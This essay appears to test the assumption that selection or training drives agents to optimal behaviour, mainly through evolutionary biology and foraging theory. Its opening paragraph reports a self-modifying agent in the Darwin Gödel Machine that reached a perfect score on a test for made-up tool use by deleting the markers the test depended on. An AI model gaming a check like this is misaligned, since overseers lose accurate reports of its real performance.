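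Lo and Zhao describe a real case that did not involve environmental change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent achieved a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

An evaluation can also become outdated as the environment changes. A benchmark built from last year's tasks may have been an excellent target then, but the more effectively a developer searches for models that do well on it now, the more closely those models will fit tasks that users no longer have.

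Selection on real outcomes can correct such errors if some agents already behave correctly, but it may take a long time. Once most agents have settled at 0.5, a lineage with the correct behaviour takes about 112 generations to grow from one in 10,000 of the population to half. If the evaluator's target is 0.35, the error does much less harm but takes about 1,600 generations to correct, so small errors in evaluation can persist almost indefinitely.

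### Whether replacement can outrun change

A defender of the selection argument can reply that AI developers don't have to wait for better variants to reproduce. A developer that finds a better model can give it to every user in a single update, so a variant can go from one copy to the whole population in a day. Developers also search deliberately, which in Lo and Zhao's model is more than 20 times as fast as selection alone. Their cycles can also be very short, and at Cursor Tab's pace of two hours or less per cycle, even 27 cycles would take little more than two days. If users' needs change over months, such a system could stay close to the optimum nearly all the time.

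This defence is convincing where feedback is quick, plentiful and accurate. There is less evidence that repeated selection keeps finding improvements. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own successful behaviours in a simulated computer environment. In one series of models, performance more than tripled after the first retraining but rose only modestly and unevenly over the next eleven rounds. The environment's basic structure never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work under larger changes.

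Faster replacement also can't make up for missing evidence. Rappeport and Nitzan build on the fact that selection follows the same equation as Bayesian updating, with each variant as a hypothesis and its share of the population as the hypothesis's probability. A statistician who started out 99.99% sure of the old behaviour would therefore typically need 27 outcomes to take the new one seriously, just as selection took 27 generations in the earlier example. A developer who initially gave the new behaviour a 10% chance would need only six or seven outcomes, but would still have to wait for them.

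How long that takes depends on whether users' experiences are independent. A million people accepting or rejecting code suggestions provide close to a million separate observations a day. In Lo and Zhao's model, everyone faces the same outcome, so a large population provides no more evidence than a small one. Financial crises and new laws also affect all users at once, and they happen rarely, so a developer could replace its model hundreds of times between two such events without learning which version would handle the next one best.

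## Moving optima in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists use the selection argument whenever they explain a trait by working out what would be best for the animal that has it. They have also measured how far wild populations are from their optimum and how long bacteria keep improving in the laboratory. These measurements allow a fairly direct test of the equilibrium assumption.

### Optimality models

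A biologist builds an optimality model by choosing a strategy set (the options open to the animal), a currency (the quantity selection is assumed to maximise) and constraints, which determine how much of the currency each option yields. Suppose the question is how many eggs a bird should lay. The strategy set is the whole numbers from 1 to 12, and the currency is the number of chicks that survive. The constraint is that the parents can carry only so much food, so each chick in a brood of $n$ survives with probability $1 - n/12$. The expected number of survivors is $n(1 - n/12)$, which reaches its maximum of three at six eggs.

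The biologist then counts the eggs in real nests. If most hold six, the model seems to explain why. This comparison assumes that past selection has had time to finish and that food was about as plentiful then as it is now. If food became scarcer a few generations ago, the birds may still lay clutches that suited the old conditions.

If most nests hold five eggs, the birds might be slightly suboptimal, with a normalised regret of about 3%, or the currency might be wrong. If the effort of raising each chick reduces the number of chicks the parents raise later by 0.2 on average, five eggs is the best choice.

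Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected in 1979 that biologists make this second move too easily. They said biologists split an animal into separate traits, invent an adaptive story for each and replace any story that fails with another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, so the architect did not create them to hold mosaics, although the mosaics there fit well enough to suggest it. A trait may likewise be a by-product of something else, or it may result from chance.

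Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to such criticism in 1990 that optimality models aren't meant to show that selection produces optimal solutions. Biologists assume optimality to test their ideas about what constrains evolution. In the example, a biologist who thinks that raising chicks wears the parents out can add eggs to some nests and check whether those parents raise fewer chicks the next year. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) also separates the method from adaptationism, the view that selection is the most important factor in evolution, and argues that the models remain useful even if that view is rejected.

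This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't support the selection argument. If biologists assume optimality and adjust the constraints until a model fits, the fit can't also be evidence that animals are near-optimal.

### The phenotypic gambit

Most optimality models leave out genetics. In 1984 Alan Grafen called this the phenotypic gambit. Biologists proceed as if each strategy had its own gene, parents passed it on intact, and mutation produced every strategy often enough to give it a chance to spread. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, describe the rationale as the idea that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on a trait that matters enough.

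The sickle-cell gene shows how the gambit can fail. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with no copy have 90% of the fitness of people with one copy, and people with two copies have 20%. Mean fitness would be highest if everyone had exactly one copy, but when two people with one copy have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and a quarter inherit none. Selection keeps the gene at a frequency of about 11%, where mean fitness is about 91% of the best possible. The population therefore has a normalised regret of about 9%, even though it is at equilibrium in a constant environment.

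### The lag behind a steadily moving optimum

Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modeled in 1993 what happens when the optimum keeps moving. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reviews their model and several related ones. In the simplest of these models, the optimum moves by the same amount $k$ every generation.

Suppose an individual with trait value $z$ has a fitness proportional to $e^{-(z-\theta)^2/2\omega^2}$, where $\theta$ is the optimum and $\omega$ is the width of the fitness peak. The trait varies between individuals, partly because of genes and partly because of other influences, such as nutrition. Let $G$ be the genetic variance, and let $V$ be $\omega^2$ plus the variance from other influences. A large $V$ means that selection is weak. If the population's average trait is a distance $L$ from the optimum, averaging over all individuals gives

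$$\text{mean fitness} \propto e^{-L^2/2(V+G)}.$$

The pull of selection on the average trait is the slope of the logarithm of this expression, $L/(V+G)$. Offspring inherit only the genetic part of their parents' advantage, so the average trait moves by $G$ times the slope per generation. The lag stops growing when the trait moves as fast as the optimum:

$$\frac{G\,L}{V+G} = k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{k(V+G)}{G}.$$

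Selection does not move a population's average trait when it is exactly at the optimum. The population can keep pace with an optimum moving at speed $k$ only if its average trait lags far enough behind for selection to move it at that speed.

Suppose we measure the trait in standard deviations, with $G = 0.5$, $V = 20$ and $k = 0.05$. The lag is then 2.05 standard deviations, so about one individual in 50 has reached the optimum. Mean fitness is about 10% lower than it would be without the lag. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the lag doubles to 4.1, but the loss rises to 34%, because the loss in log fitness grows with the square of the lag. Halving the genetic variance lowers mean fitness almost as much as doubling the speed.

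Biologists call the fitness lost in this way the lag load. It persists even though selection is working properly and the population has reached a steady state. The selection argument is right that the individuals that leave the most offspring are better than their rivals, but nearly all of them are on the same side of the optimum.

The speed $k$ is how far the optimum moves per generation, so species with longer generations lag further. If the optimum moves by 0.05 standard deviations a year, an insect that breeds every year lags by 2.05 and one that breeds every two years lags by 4.1.

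After a single sudden shift, the population closes a fixed share of the gap each generation. With the numbers above, that share is 2.4%, so closing half the gap takes about 28 generations. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes a race between adaptation and extinction if the shift pushes mean fitness below one. An earlier analysis it cites found that a population can survive only if it starts out large and the initial mismatch isn't too large.

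### The critical rate of change

A lagging population can also die out when the optimum moves steadily. Let $R$ be the average number of surviving offspring per individual when the average trait is at the optimum. The population can replace itself only if $R$ times the fraction of fitness that remains is at least one, which gives a critical speed of

$$k_c = G\sqrt{\frac{2\ln R}{V+G}}.$$

For $R = 1.5$, the critical speed is about 0.099. At a speed of 0.05, each individual leaves 1.35 surviving offspring on average, so the population grows. At 0.10, the average is just below one, and at 0.12 the population shrinks by 17% per generation. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) notes that extinction comes much sooner above the critical speed, and that most predictions of the time to extinction have required simulating individual organisms.

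Populations seem able to sustain only slow adaptation. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, the median population's average trait moved by 0.056 standard deviations per generation, close to the speed in the example. The median time to extinction was 141 generations, and long-term survival was common only where the environment changed slowly. So when an environment changes quickly, selection may fail to keep a population alive, let alone near-optimal.

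The formulas above hold genetic variance constant, although selection reduces it and mutation replenishes it. *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change* (Lynch, Gabriel and Wood, 1991) includes both processes in a model of clonal organisms. The critical speed then depends on how fast the population grows at the optimum and how much new variance mutation supplies, but not on the strength of selection. Stronger selection makes each unit of lag reduce fitness more, but it also shortens the lag, and the two effects cancel.

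They also let the optimum oscillate over a year, by 7 units in each direction. With high mutational variance, their formula gives a trait that swings by only about 3.5 units and peaks two months after the optimum does. With a hundredth of that variance, the trait swings by 0.4 units. Such a population fits past conditions better than current ones, and a biologist who measured it on a single day could easily mistake the delay for a constraint.

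### Does fitness always rise?

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem appears to prove that selection always raises fitness until no useful variation remains.

George Price showed in 1972 that the theorem describes only the direct effect of selection on gene frequencies, holding everything else that influences fitness fixed. Fisher counted the rest as "deterioration of the environment", which includes changes in the weather, in competing organisms and in the other genes that a gene interacts with. Total fitness can therefore fall while the theorem remains true.

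In the example with a lag of 2.05, the slope of log fitness is 0.1, so the genetic variance in relative fitness is about $0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. Selection therefore raises mean fitness by about 0.5% every generation, as the theorem implies, but the optimum then moves and mean fitness falls by the same amount. After a thousand generations, mean fitness is unchanged, even though the gains from selection multiplied together come to more than a hundredfold. Similarly, a developer could release a series of models, each better than the last at current tasks, without ever getting closer to the best possible performance.

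The theorem also doesn't show how close a population is to its optimum. Improvement stops when the genetic variance in fitness runs out, however far the population is from that optimum.

### Fifty thousand generations in a constant environment

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* tests how long selection takes to reach an optimum that doesn't move. In 1988 he founded 12 populations from the same ancestor, in flasks with a small amount of sugar. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the sugar runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can later revive the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants to see which multiplies faster.

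In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew on average about 70% faster than the ancestor in these contests. Roughly half of that gain came in the first 5,000 generations, but fitness was still rising at the end. A curve that rises more and more slowly without a limit fitted the data better than one that levels off. When they fitted the unlimited curve to the first 20,000 generations alone, it predicted the remaining 30,000 well.

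After 5,000 generations of selection in the same flasks, the bacteria therefore still had a normalised regret of at least about 20%, relative to what their descendants achieved. In Lynch, Gabriel and Wood's model, a single clone adapting to a fixed new optimum in the laboratory covers 95% of the distance in about one to ten years, for the parameters they consider plausible. Lenski's bacteria were still improving after more than 20 years. The model has one trait with one peak, whereas a bacterium has thousands of genes and can improve in many ways.

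By generation 20,000, the bacteria had reached over 90% of their fitness at generation 50,000. This gives some support to the equilibrium assumption, because they may have been close enough to the optimum for many purposes. But nobody knows how much higher fitness could go, so the remaining regret has no known upper limit. Conditions in the flasks also aren't perfectly constant for the bacteria, because their waste products change the medium, and one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been there all along.

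### Breeding dates in wild birds and mammals

In the wild, the optimum moves from year to year. De Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues measured this movement for breeding date in *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date*. They assembled 39 datasets on 13 bird and 8 mammal species. Each dataset covered between 9 and 63 years and included individual animals' breeding dates and numbers of offspring. They fitted the bell-shaped fitness curve from the lag model and let its peak shift from year to year. For comparison, they also fitted models with a fixed peak, no peak and no selection.

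Models in which selection changed over time received about 75% of the statistical support, and models with an optimum received 54%. In birds, the optimal breeding date typically varied between years by 1.9 times the spread of breeding dates within a year. The strength of selection also varied, but its direction rarely changed. In most bird populations, earlier breeders had more offspring year after year.

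The average optimum for birds was 3.7 standard deviations earlier than the average breeding date, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 7.5. The loss of fitness is smaller than this distance suggests, because the typical fitness peak was broad. Putting the averages for birds into the formula for mean fitness gives a loss of about 16% of a year's offspring. This figure is rough because it combines averages from very different populations.

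Even if the birds didn't respond at all to yearly fluctuations in their optimum, those fluctuations would add only about a quarter as much to the loss in log fitness as the constant gap between the birds and their average optimum does. Most of the apparent regret therefore comes from that constant gap rather than from failing to keep up with yearly changes.

The birds do follow the yearly optimum to some extent. De Villemereuil writes in *Fluctuating selection study in PNAS!* that many bird populations track it "from afar". He and his colleagues looked at individuals that bred in two consecutive years, whose changes in timing between those years can't be genetic. In birds, the correlation between these changes and the movement of the optimum was 0.25. In mammals it was 0.13, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

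The birds may stay so far from the optimum because they truly lag behind it, for example as the climate warms. But the gap may also be smaller than it looks. Well-fed birds tend to breed early and to raise many chicks, so a study that doesn't measure nutrition will overestimate the benefit of early breeding. The birds might also compete for nesting territories, which favours breeding before one's neighbours whatever the date. And early breeding might reduce the parents' later survival, which a count of one year's offspring leaves out.

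*Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited* (Hadfield and Reed, 2022) re-examines the explanation based on nutrition. The original theory implied that biologists overestimate the advantage of breeding early, and that birds nevertheless breed later than the optimum on average. Hadfield and Reed show that neither result holds if the relationship between nutrition and breeding date can itself evolve. They can recover the first result by assuming that well-fed birds benefit more from breeding early. The true gap between the average breeding date and the optimum is therefore uncertain, and so is the birds' regret.

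The hihi, a rare New Zealand bird, has the narrowest fitness peak in the collection, so errors in timing reduce its fitness more. An average breeding date one standard deviation from the optimum would reduce a hihi population's yearly offspring by about 11%, compared with about 1% for a typical bird population in the study. *Can threatened species adapt in a restored habitat?* estimates that the best laying date is 5 October, but hihi most often lay around 1 November. The paper predicts no evolutionary response. *Variation in shape and consistency of selection* (Rutschmann, 2022) compared two hihi populations. On the island of Tiritiri Mātangi, the optimum seemed to move between years, which implied a substantial lag load in addition to the loss from generally laying too late. At Kārori, steady selection for earlier laying fitted the data better.

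### Which traits are near their optimum

According to the lag formula, a trait will be near its optimum if the optimum moves slowly, selection is strong and the trait has plenty of genetic variance. Orzack and Sober report that biologists expect feeding behaviour and sex ratios to be near-optimal because both clearly affect evolutionary success. The sex ratio also has an unusually stable optimum in many species. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if daughters become scarce, parents who produce more of them tend to have more grandchildren. This remains true when the climate or food supply changes.

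Even under strong selection, a trait evolves slowly if little of its variation is genetic. *High thermal plasticity, low heritability and constant directional selection on breeding phenology* describes a live-bearing ectotherm, an animal that depends on outside heat, whose breeding dates remain under selection in the same direction. Because the heritability of these dates is low, the lag formula predicts that they will respond slowly, however much the animals would gain from a change.

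Some traits look suboptimal but may be near-optimal once we allow for imprecision. *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* re-analyses data on guinea pigs, whose most common litter size is not the one that leaves the most surviving young. Suppose that litters of two, three, four and five leave 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 1.0 survivors, and that a mother can't control her litter size exactly. If she is equally likely to hit her target, fall one short or exceed it by one, a target of four gives 2.1 survivors on average and a target of three gives 2.4. She does better by aiming below the peak, because a litter one above the peak leaves far fewer survivors than a litter one below it.

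Animals can also stay near a moving optimum by adjusting during their own lives, which biologists call plasticity. If these adjustments cover 80% of the optimum's movement, evolution has to cover only the other 20%. In the earlier example, this reduces the lag to a fifth and the loss of mean fitness from 10% to 0.4%. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* applies an extended version of Lynch and Lande's model to the laying dates of wild birds. It compares how much the best laying date shifts with temperature to how much individual birds shift theirs.

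But plasticity relies on cues, which can become misleading. Great tits in the Dutch Hoge Veluwe use spring temperature to time their laying so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope* follows this population from 1973 to 2016. Climate change has widened the gap between the birds' timing and the caterpillar peak, and selection for early laying has become stronger. It favours females that lay earlier at any given temperature, not females that respond more strongly to temperature. Each bird still adjusts to the weather every spring, much as a frozen AI system adjusts to its context, but the rule linking temperature to laying date is now outdated.

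## Equilibrium in foraging and ecological theory

A bird makes many decisions a day about where to look for food, but only one or a few a year about when to lay eggs. Ecologists have developed optimal foraging theory since the 1960s to work out which feeding decisions would serve an animal best. Two classic models describe the behaviour that animals should settle into. One covers how long an animal stays at a food source, and the other covers how animals spread out among several. Neither explains how animals reach that behaviour or what happens if conditions change before they do.

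### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes, and a patch usually yields less the longer an animal feeds there. Let $g(t)$ be the food an animal has gained after $t$ seconds in a patch, and let $T$ be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, the animal's long-run rate of gain is

$$R = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}, \qquad \text{which is highest when} \qquad g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}.$$

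The left side of the second equation is the animal's current rate of gain in the patch, and the right side is its average rate across the whole habitat, including travel time. The animal should therefore leave when its current rate falls to the average. This is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976.

Suppose a bird has caught $24t/(t+40)$ insects after $t$ seconds in a patch and takes 10 seconds to fly to the next one. It maximises its average catch rate by staying 20 seconds. It then catches 8 insects every 30 seconds, or 16 a minute, and is still catching them at that rate when it leaves. If the flight takes 40 seconds, the best stay is 40 seconds and the average falls to 9 insects a minute. A bird that still left after 20 seconds would average 8 a minute, a normalised regret of 11%. So an animal can stay half as long as the theorem predicts and still do fairly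 well.

According to *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990), the model assumes that the forager already knows how much food patches yield and how often it will find them, and that it doesn't use anything it might learn along the way. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1990) adds the assumption that the environment repeats itself. The average is then a fixed number that the animal already knows.

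Suppose flights take 10 seconds again but the number of insects in every patch halves. The best stay is still 20 seconds, and the best average is now 8 insects a minute. A bird that leaves when its rate falls to the old average of 16 will abandon each patch after 2.4 seconds and catch only 3.3 insects a minute, a normalised regret of 59%. A bird that always leaves after 20 seconds will still average 8. The two birds behaved identically before the change. The theorem gives no reason to expect one rule over the other because, as Stephens points out, it gives a condition that the best stay satisfies, not a method for deciding when to leave.

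The first bird can recover by replacing the old average with the rate it achieves. It will then stay 53 seconds per patch and catch 6.5 insects a minute. If it revises its average again, it will stay 27 seconds and catch 7.9 a minute, within 2% of the optimum. But it has to visit enough patches to measure each average, and the food supply must not change again before it finishes. Eliassen (2009) notes that classic foraging models often leave out this process of arriving at the best behaviour.

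### Predictions and observations

The best-known success is an experiment R. J. Cowie published in 1977. He let great tits feed in an aviary where all the patches started with the same amount of food, and varied the travel time between them. The birds stayed longer in a patch when travel took longer, as the theorem predicts, but also longer than a model based on food intake alone predicted. When Cowie subtracted the energy the birds spent on travelling and searching, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the data. The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* uses this result to show how the theory produces testable predictions. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, object that Cowie should have measured this energy use experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally.

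Early reviewers were optimistic. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977), in *Optimal foraging*, concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. Later counts were less favourable. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, compared the theorem's quantitative predictions with the results of 33 studies:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the prediction | 3 |
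| Animals mostly stayed too long | 19 |
| Animals mostly left too early | 2 |
| Both errors about equally common | 2 |
| Inconsistent, direction unclear | 7 |

If the animals were only imprecise, they should have left too early about as often as too late, so Nonacs thinks the theorem omits something important, such as predators. In his simulations, a forager has a 10% chance of meeting a hidden predator in its first time step in a patch, but less than a 2% chance by the tenth, because a patch that has been safe so far probably has no predators. Moving to another patch carries a 5% risk of death. The best policy is then to stay longer than the theorem predicts, so animals that seem to stay too long may have little regret when survival is counted as well as food.

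But many of the 33 studies were done in laboratories, with no predators. To explain those results, we have to suppose that the animals were still following a rule suited to the wild. They would then have real regret in the laboratory, even if the same rule is near-optimal elsewhere.

In two of the studies, starlings and pigeons stayed longer in a patch after an unusually long journey, although the average travel time hadn't changed. This is a mistake if journeys vary at random around a fixed average, but it makes sense if a long journey is a sign that the next ones will also be long.

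Stephens modelled when a forager benefits from responding to recent experience in this way. In his model, one food source switches between good and bad but always looks the same, while another is always mediocre. Suppose one bush gives ten berries a visit when it is good and none when it is bad, and it is good half the time. A second bush always gives six. If the first bush's state is independent from one visit to the next, a bird should ignore its experience and always feed at the second. If the state persists to the next visit with probability 0.9, the bird can average 6.9 berries a visit by feeding at the first bush until it turns bad, making five visits to the second, and then trying the first again. With a persistence of 0.99, the best policy of this kind averages about 7.7, close to the 8 that a bird would get if it always knew the state.

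Learning therefore helps most when conditions last. This seems to contradict the psychologist Timothy Johnston's 1982 suggestion that the main benefit of learning is to let animals adapt to conditions that change within their lifetime. Stephens reconciles the two by considering predictability between generations separately from predictability within a lifetime. Learning is most useful when the parents' environment is a poor predictor of their offspring's but an animal's own past is a good predictor of its future.

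Stephens and John Krebs reviewed 125 foraging studies. Only 11 clearly matched a quantitative prediction, though about 64% of the 125 weren't designed to test one. By contrast, nearly every relevant study found that animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer. Any model in which animals maximise their rate of food intake would predict this, so it provides little support for the exact optimum. Stephens concludes only that foragers tend to choose options that give them more food in less time.

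### Objections about time and change

Pierce and Ollason reject the whole approach, and several of their eight reasons concern time. One is that animals may not have reached the optimum yet. They cite the ecologist Martin Cody's suggestion that populations may spend more time approaching moving optima than at them. They also report that, under some proposed learning rules, a forager would need infinite time to reach the optimum in Charnov's theorem. This is the lesser problem, because an animal can get close to the optimum quickly without ever reaching it, like the bird that revised its average twice. The greater problem is that the optimum may move before the animal gets close.

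Pierce and Ollason also argue that evolution never works on a fixed problem. The organ that became the vertebrate eye was useful at every stage, but what it contributed to survival kept changing as it developed. They argue that this would happen even in a constant environment, because each change in the animals alters which further changes help them. This is a good reason not to assume that an animal's ancestors were always solving the problem posed by its present way of life. But the problem can stay much the same when conditions are simple enough. Lenski's bacteria, for example, kept getting better at growing in the same flasks for 50,000 generations.

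Another objection is that nobody can test whether animals are optimal, because with hindsight there is always some function for which a behaviour is optimal. Maynard Smith had already argued in 1978 that biologists only assume optimality. Pierce and Ollason reply to this defence that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging.

Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) reply in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted* that Pierce and Ollason are attacking a straw man, and that optimality modellers have a much more sophisticated view of organisms and of the constraints on evolution than the critics allow. They agree with some of the complaints near the end of Pierce and Ollason's list, about how researchers had tested foraging models.

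Stephens regrets the name "optimal foraging" because it suggests that there is a single best way to forage, which he says the theory doesn't claim. Testing a foraging model's predictions means testing its currency (the quantity the animal is assumed to maximise), strategy set and constraints together. He gives the example of an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. Juncos that were getting enough food preferred a fixed reward to a variable one with the same average, while those running short preferred the variable one. A bird that needs 12 seeds to survive the night should gamble on 5 or 15 seeds rather than accept a guaranteed 10, but a bird that needs 8 should take the 10. The experiment showed that maximising average intake was the wrong goal to assume.

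Like Parker and Maynard Smith's defence, these replies support the method without showing that animals are near-optimal. Orzack and Sober similarly distinguish evidence that selection influenced a trait from evidence that the trait is optimal. In 1994 they knew of only two sets of studies in evolutionary biology that had made this distinction.

### Evolutionary traps

A trait can exist because of past selection without being useful now. The human appendix, according to Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), once housed bacteria that digested cellulose. An evolutionary trap is more harmful. It arises when the environment changes so quickly that a rule that used to work leads animals to prefer a bad option to a better one that is still available.

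The biologists Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan documented such a case in 2018. Cattle ranching had brought a foreign plantain to a meadow in Nevada where Edith's checkerspot butterflies laid their eggs on a small native plant. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain, so the butterflies evolved to prefer it and eventually stopped using the native plant. In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the insects, which need warmth, and the population died out. Butterflies that used the native plant recolonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014.

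This case largely fits the selection argument, since the better behaviour spread until every butterfly had it. But its spread also removed variation that the population later needed. Singer and Parmesan concluded that the population could have survived if some butterflies had kept using the native plant. The population's behaviour was probably close to the best available while the cattle were there, but this did not protect it once the cattle left.

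### When the best choice depends on others

An animal's best feeding place also depends on where the others feed. In the ideal free distribution, which Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas proposed in 1969, animals spread out so that none can gain by moving. Suppose people throw 30 pieces of bread a minute into one end of a pond and 10 into the other. If 30 ducks gather at the first end and 10 at the second, each duck gets one piece a minute and has no reason to move. "Ideal" means every duck knows what it would get at each end, and "free" means it can move to either end without losing time or energy. In the simplest version, the ducks are also equally good at competing for bread.

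This distribution is an equilibrium by definition, so the model doesn't show that ducks will reach it. If the people swap ends, 30 ducks will share 10 pieces a minute while 10 ducks share 30. A duck at the crowded end will get a third of a piece a minute but could get 2.7 by crossing, so its normalised regret is 88%. The ducks return to equilibrium once 20 of them have crossed. If the people keep swapping ends before that many can cross, the ducks may never reach it.

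Even at equilibrium, the flock as a whole may do badly. Suppose each duck at one end gets one piece a minute however many ducks are there. At the other end, ducks get in each other's way, so that each of $n$ ducks gets $3 - n/15$ pieces a minute. Thirty of the 40 ducks will go to the second end, and every duck will get one piece a minute. The flock would do best if only 15 went there. Those 15 would get two pieces each, and the flock's total would rise from 40 to 55 pieces a minute. At equilibrium, then, no duck can gain by moving, but the flock has a normalised regret of 27% compared with the best arrangement.

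In *Suboptimal foraging theory*, Railsback (2022) argues that ecologists should stop looking for optimal behaviour in systems where many different animals compete. The food and danger in each place depend on what all the animals do, so nobody can calculate the best plan for each one. He and the ecologist Bret Harvey propose *state- and prediction-based theory* instead. In this theory, each animal predicts that current conditions will last, estimates how well it would do by staying in each available place until some future date, and chooses the best one. Both the prediction and the assumption that it will stay put are usually wrong, but the animal decides again the next day with new information.

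They tested this method in a model where the best plan was already known. Foragers choose daily among five patches for ten days:

| Patch | Daily chance of finding food | Daily chance of surviving predators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Daily risks accumulate, so a forager that spends all ten days in patch 2 has a 60% chance of escaping predators, compared with 20% in patch 3. The optimal plan comes from dynamic programming, which starts with the last day and works backwards. Foragers that used the approximate method had patch choices and survival rates very close to those under the optimal plan. They began in patch 3 and moved to safer patches unless they had been unlucky in finding food.

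Railsback then added effects that make it impractical to calculate an optimal plan for each forager. In one version, every successful forager makes food slightly harder to find for those that use the patch after it. Some foragers use patch 4, which would never make sense without competition because patch 3 offers as much food and less danger. In another version, a patch becomes safer as more foragers gather there. Patch 3 with 40 foragers is as safe as an empty patch 2, and foragers concentrate in patch 3. The decision method stayed the same in both versions.

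Ralisback and colleagues used similar methods in models of trout and salmon that help people manage rivers, for example when deciding how much water to release from a dam. Each simulated fish chooses among dozens or hundreds of places as flow and temperature change. The simulated fish reproduce how real fish respond to competition, temperature and predators. This is evidence that the method describes fish realistically, but not that fish are near-optimal, since an accurate model of animals that make mistakes would also reproduce the mistakes. Railsback and Harvey could compare the foragers in the five-patch model with an optimum, but nobody can calculate one for the river models, so the fishes' regret is unknown.

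Railsback also considers training simulated animals by machine learning. He objects that learned behaviour solves only the exact problem used in training, whereas in a competing population even the chance death of a dominant animal creates a new situation for the others. This is too strong as a general claim, because the networks that Genewein and colleagues trained could predict sequences that were not in their training data. But those sequences came from the same process as the training data, and the process that generates an animal's situations may not be so stable when the members of a population keep responding to each other.

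The approximate method can also fail if too many animals use it at once. Suppose all the ducks assume current conditions will last after the people on the pond swap ends. The 30 ducks at the crowded end see the others getting three pieces a minute each, and they all cross together. Now 40 ducks share 30 pieces a minute, and the 10 that fall at the other end go uneaten. If the ducks decide one at a time, each seeing where the others have gone, the same method brings them to equilibrium after 20 crossings.

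## Tasks that change in response to the agent

If all the ducks cross the pond at once, they remove the advantage of crossing. Similarly, if a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street, the street becomes busy, so the best route depends on what the app recommends.

Cases like this raise an objection to both the training argument and the selection argument. Both conclude that agents end up close to the best policy, which requires the best policy to stay the same long enough for agents to reach it. But people, companies and other AI systems respond to a deployed agent, and they have more reason to respond as it improves. Their responses can change which policy is best. A task is co-evolving if its content changes because the agents that face it change.

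Learning faster may not help when a task changes in response to the agent. Suppose the best policy is a number, and each month the agent closes part of the gap between its policy and that number. If the number drifts independently of the agent, an agent that closes more of the gap each month stays closer to it. If the number moves away by as much as the agent moves, the gap stays the same however fast the agent learns. If it moves away by half as much, the gap still closes, but more slowly. The objection depends on how strongly others respond, and in which direction.

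### Organisms that help to make their problems

Biologists had a version of this debate decades ago. Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, describes the modern view as one in which the outside world sets "problems" and organisms evolve to "solve" them. Richard Lewontin argued that this picture is misleading, because organisms help to make the problems. In 1983 he expressed the difference in equations. Let $O$ stand for the organism and $E$ for its environment. In the conventional picture,

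$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E),$$

so the environment follows its own course and organisms adapt to it. Lewontin replaced $g(E)$ with $g(O,E)$, which makes each a moving target for the other. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* adds that the word "selection", with its echo of animal breeding, still encourages biologists to see organisms as passive objects.

Biologists call it *niche construction* when organisms change their own environment and so the selection they face. Earthworms, for example, suit the soil largely because they have changed it. They produce a lot of dilute urine and would dry out on most land. *Multiple routes to adaptation* explains that they survive by working the soil until they can draw water from it more easily.

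In this example, endogenous change helps the agent. A company that paints lines on its warehouse floor for its robots to follow is also changing the task, and the change makes a good policy easier to find. Only cases where the task changes to the agent's disadvantage would support the objection.

Some biologists think Lewontin was attacking a view that nobody held. Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, points out that Darwin wrote a book in 1881 on how earthworms suit an environment that they have shaped. When the biologist George Williams insisted in 1992 that organisms adapt to their environment, "never vice versa", he was denying only that environments adapt to organisms. Both sides accept that organisms change the environments they adapt to, and the objection depends only on that feedback.

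Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis of 1973 is the best-known account of rivals that change each other's task. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, it proposes that species must keep adapting to survive among others that are also evolving. Van Valen found in the fossil record that, within many groups of related organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out didn't depend on how long it had existed. If lineages steadily approached a fixed optimum, older ones should be less likely to die out. The fossils therefore suggest that the optimum moves, but they don't show that rivals move it, because a constantly changing climate could produce the same pattern.

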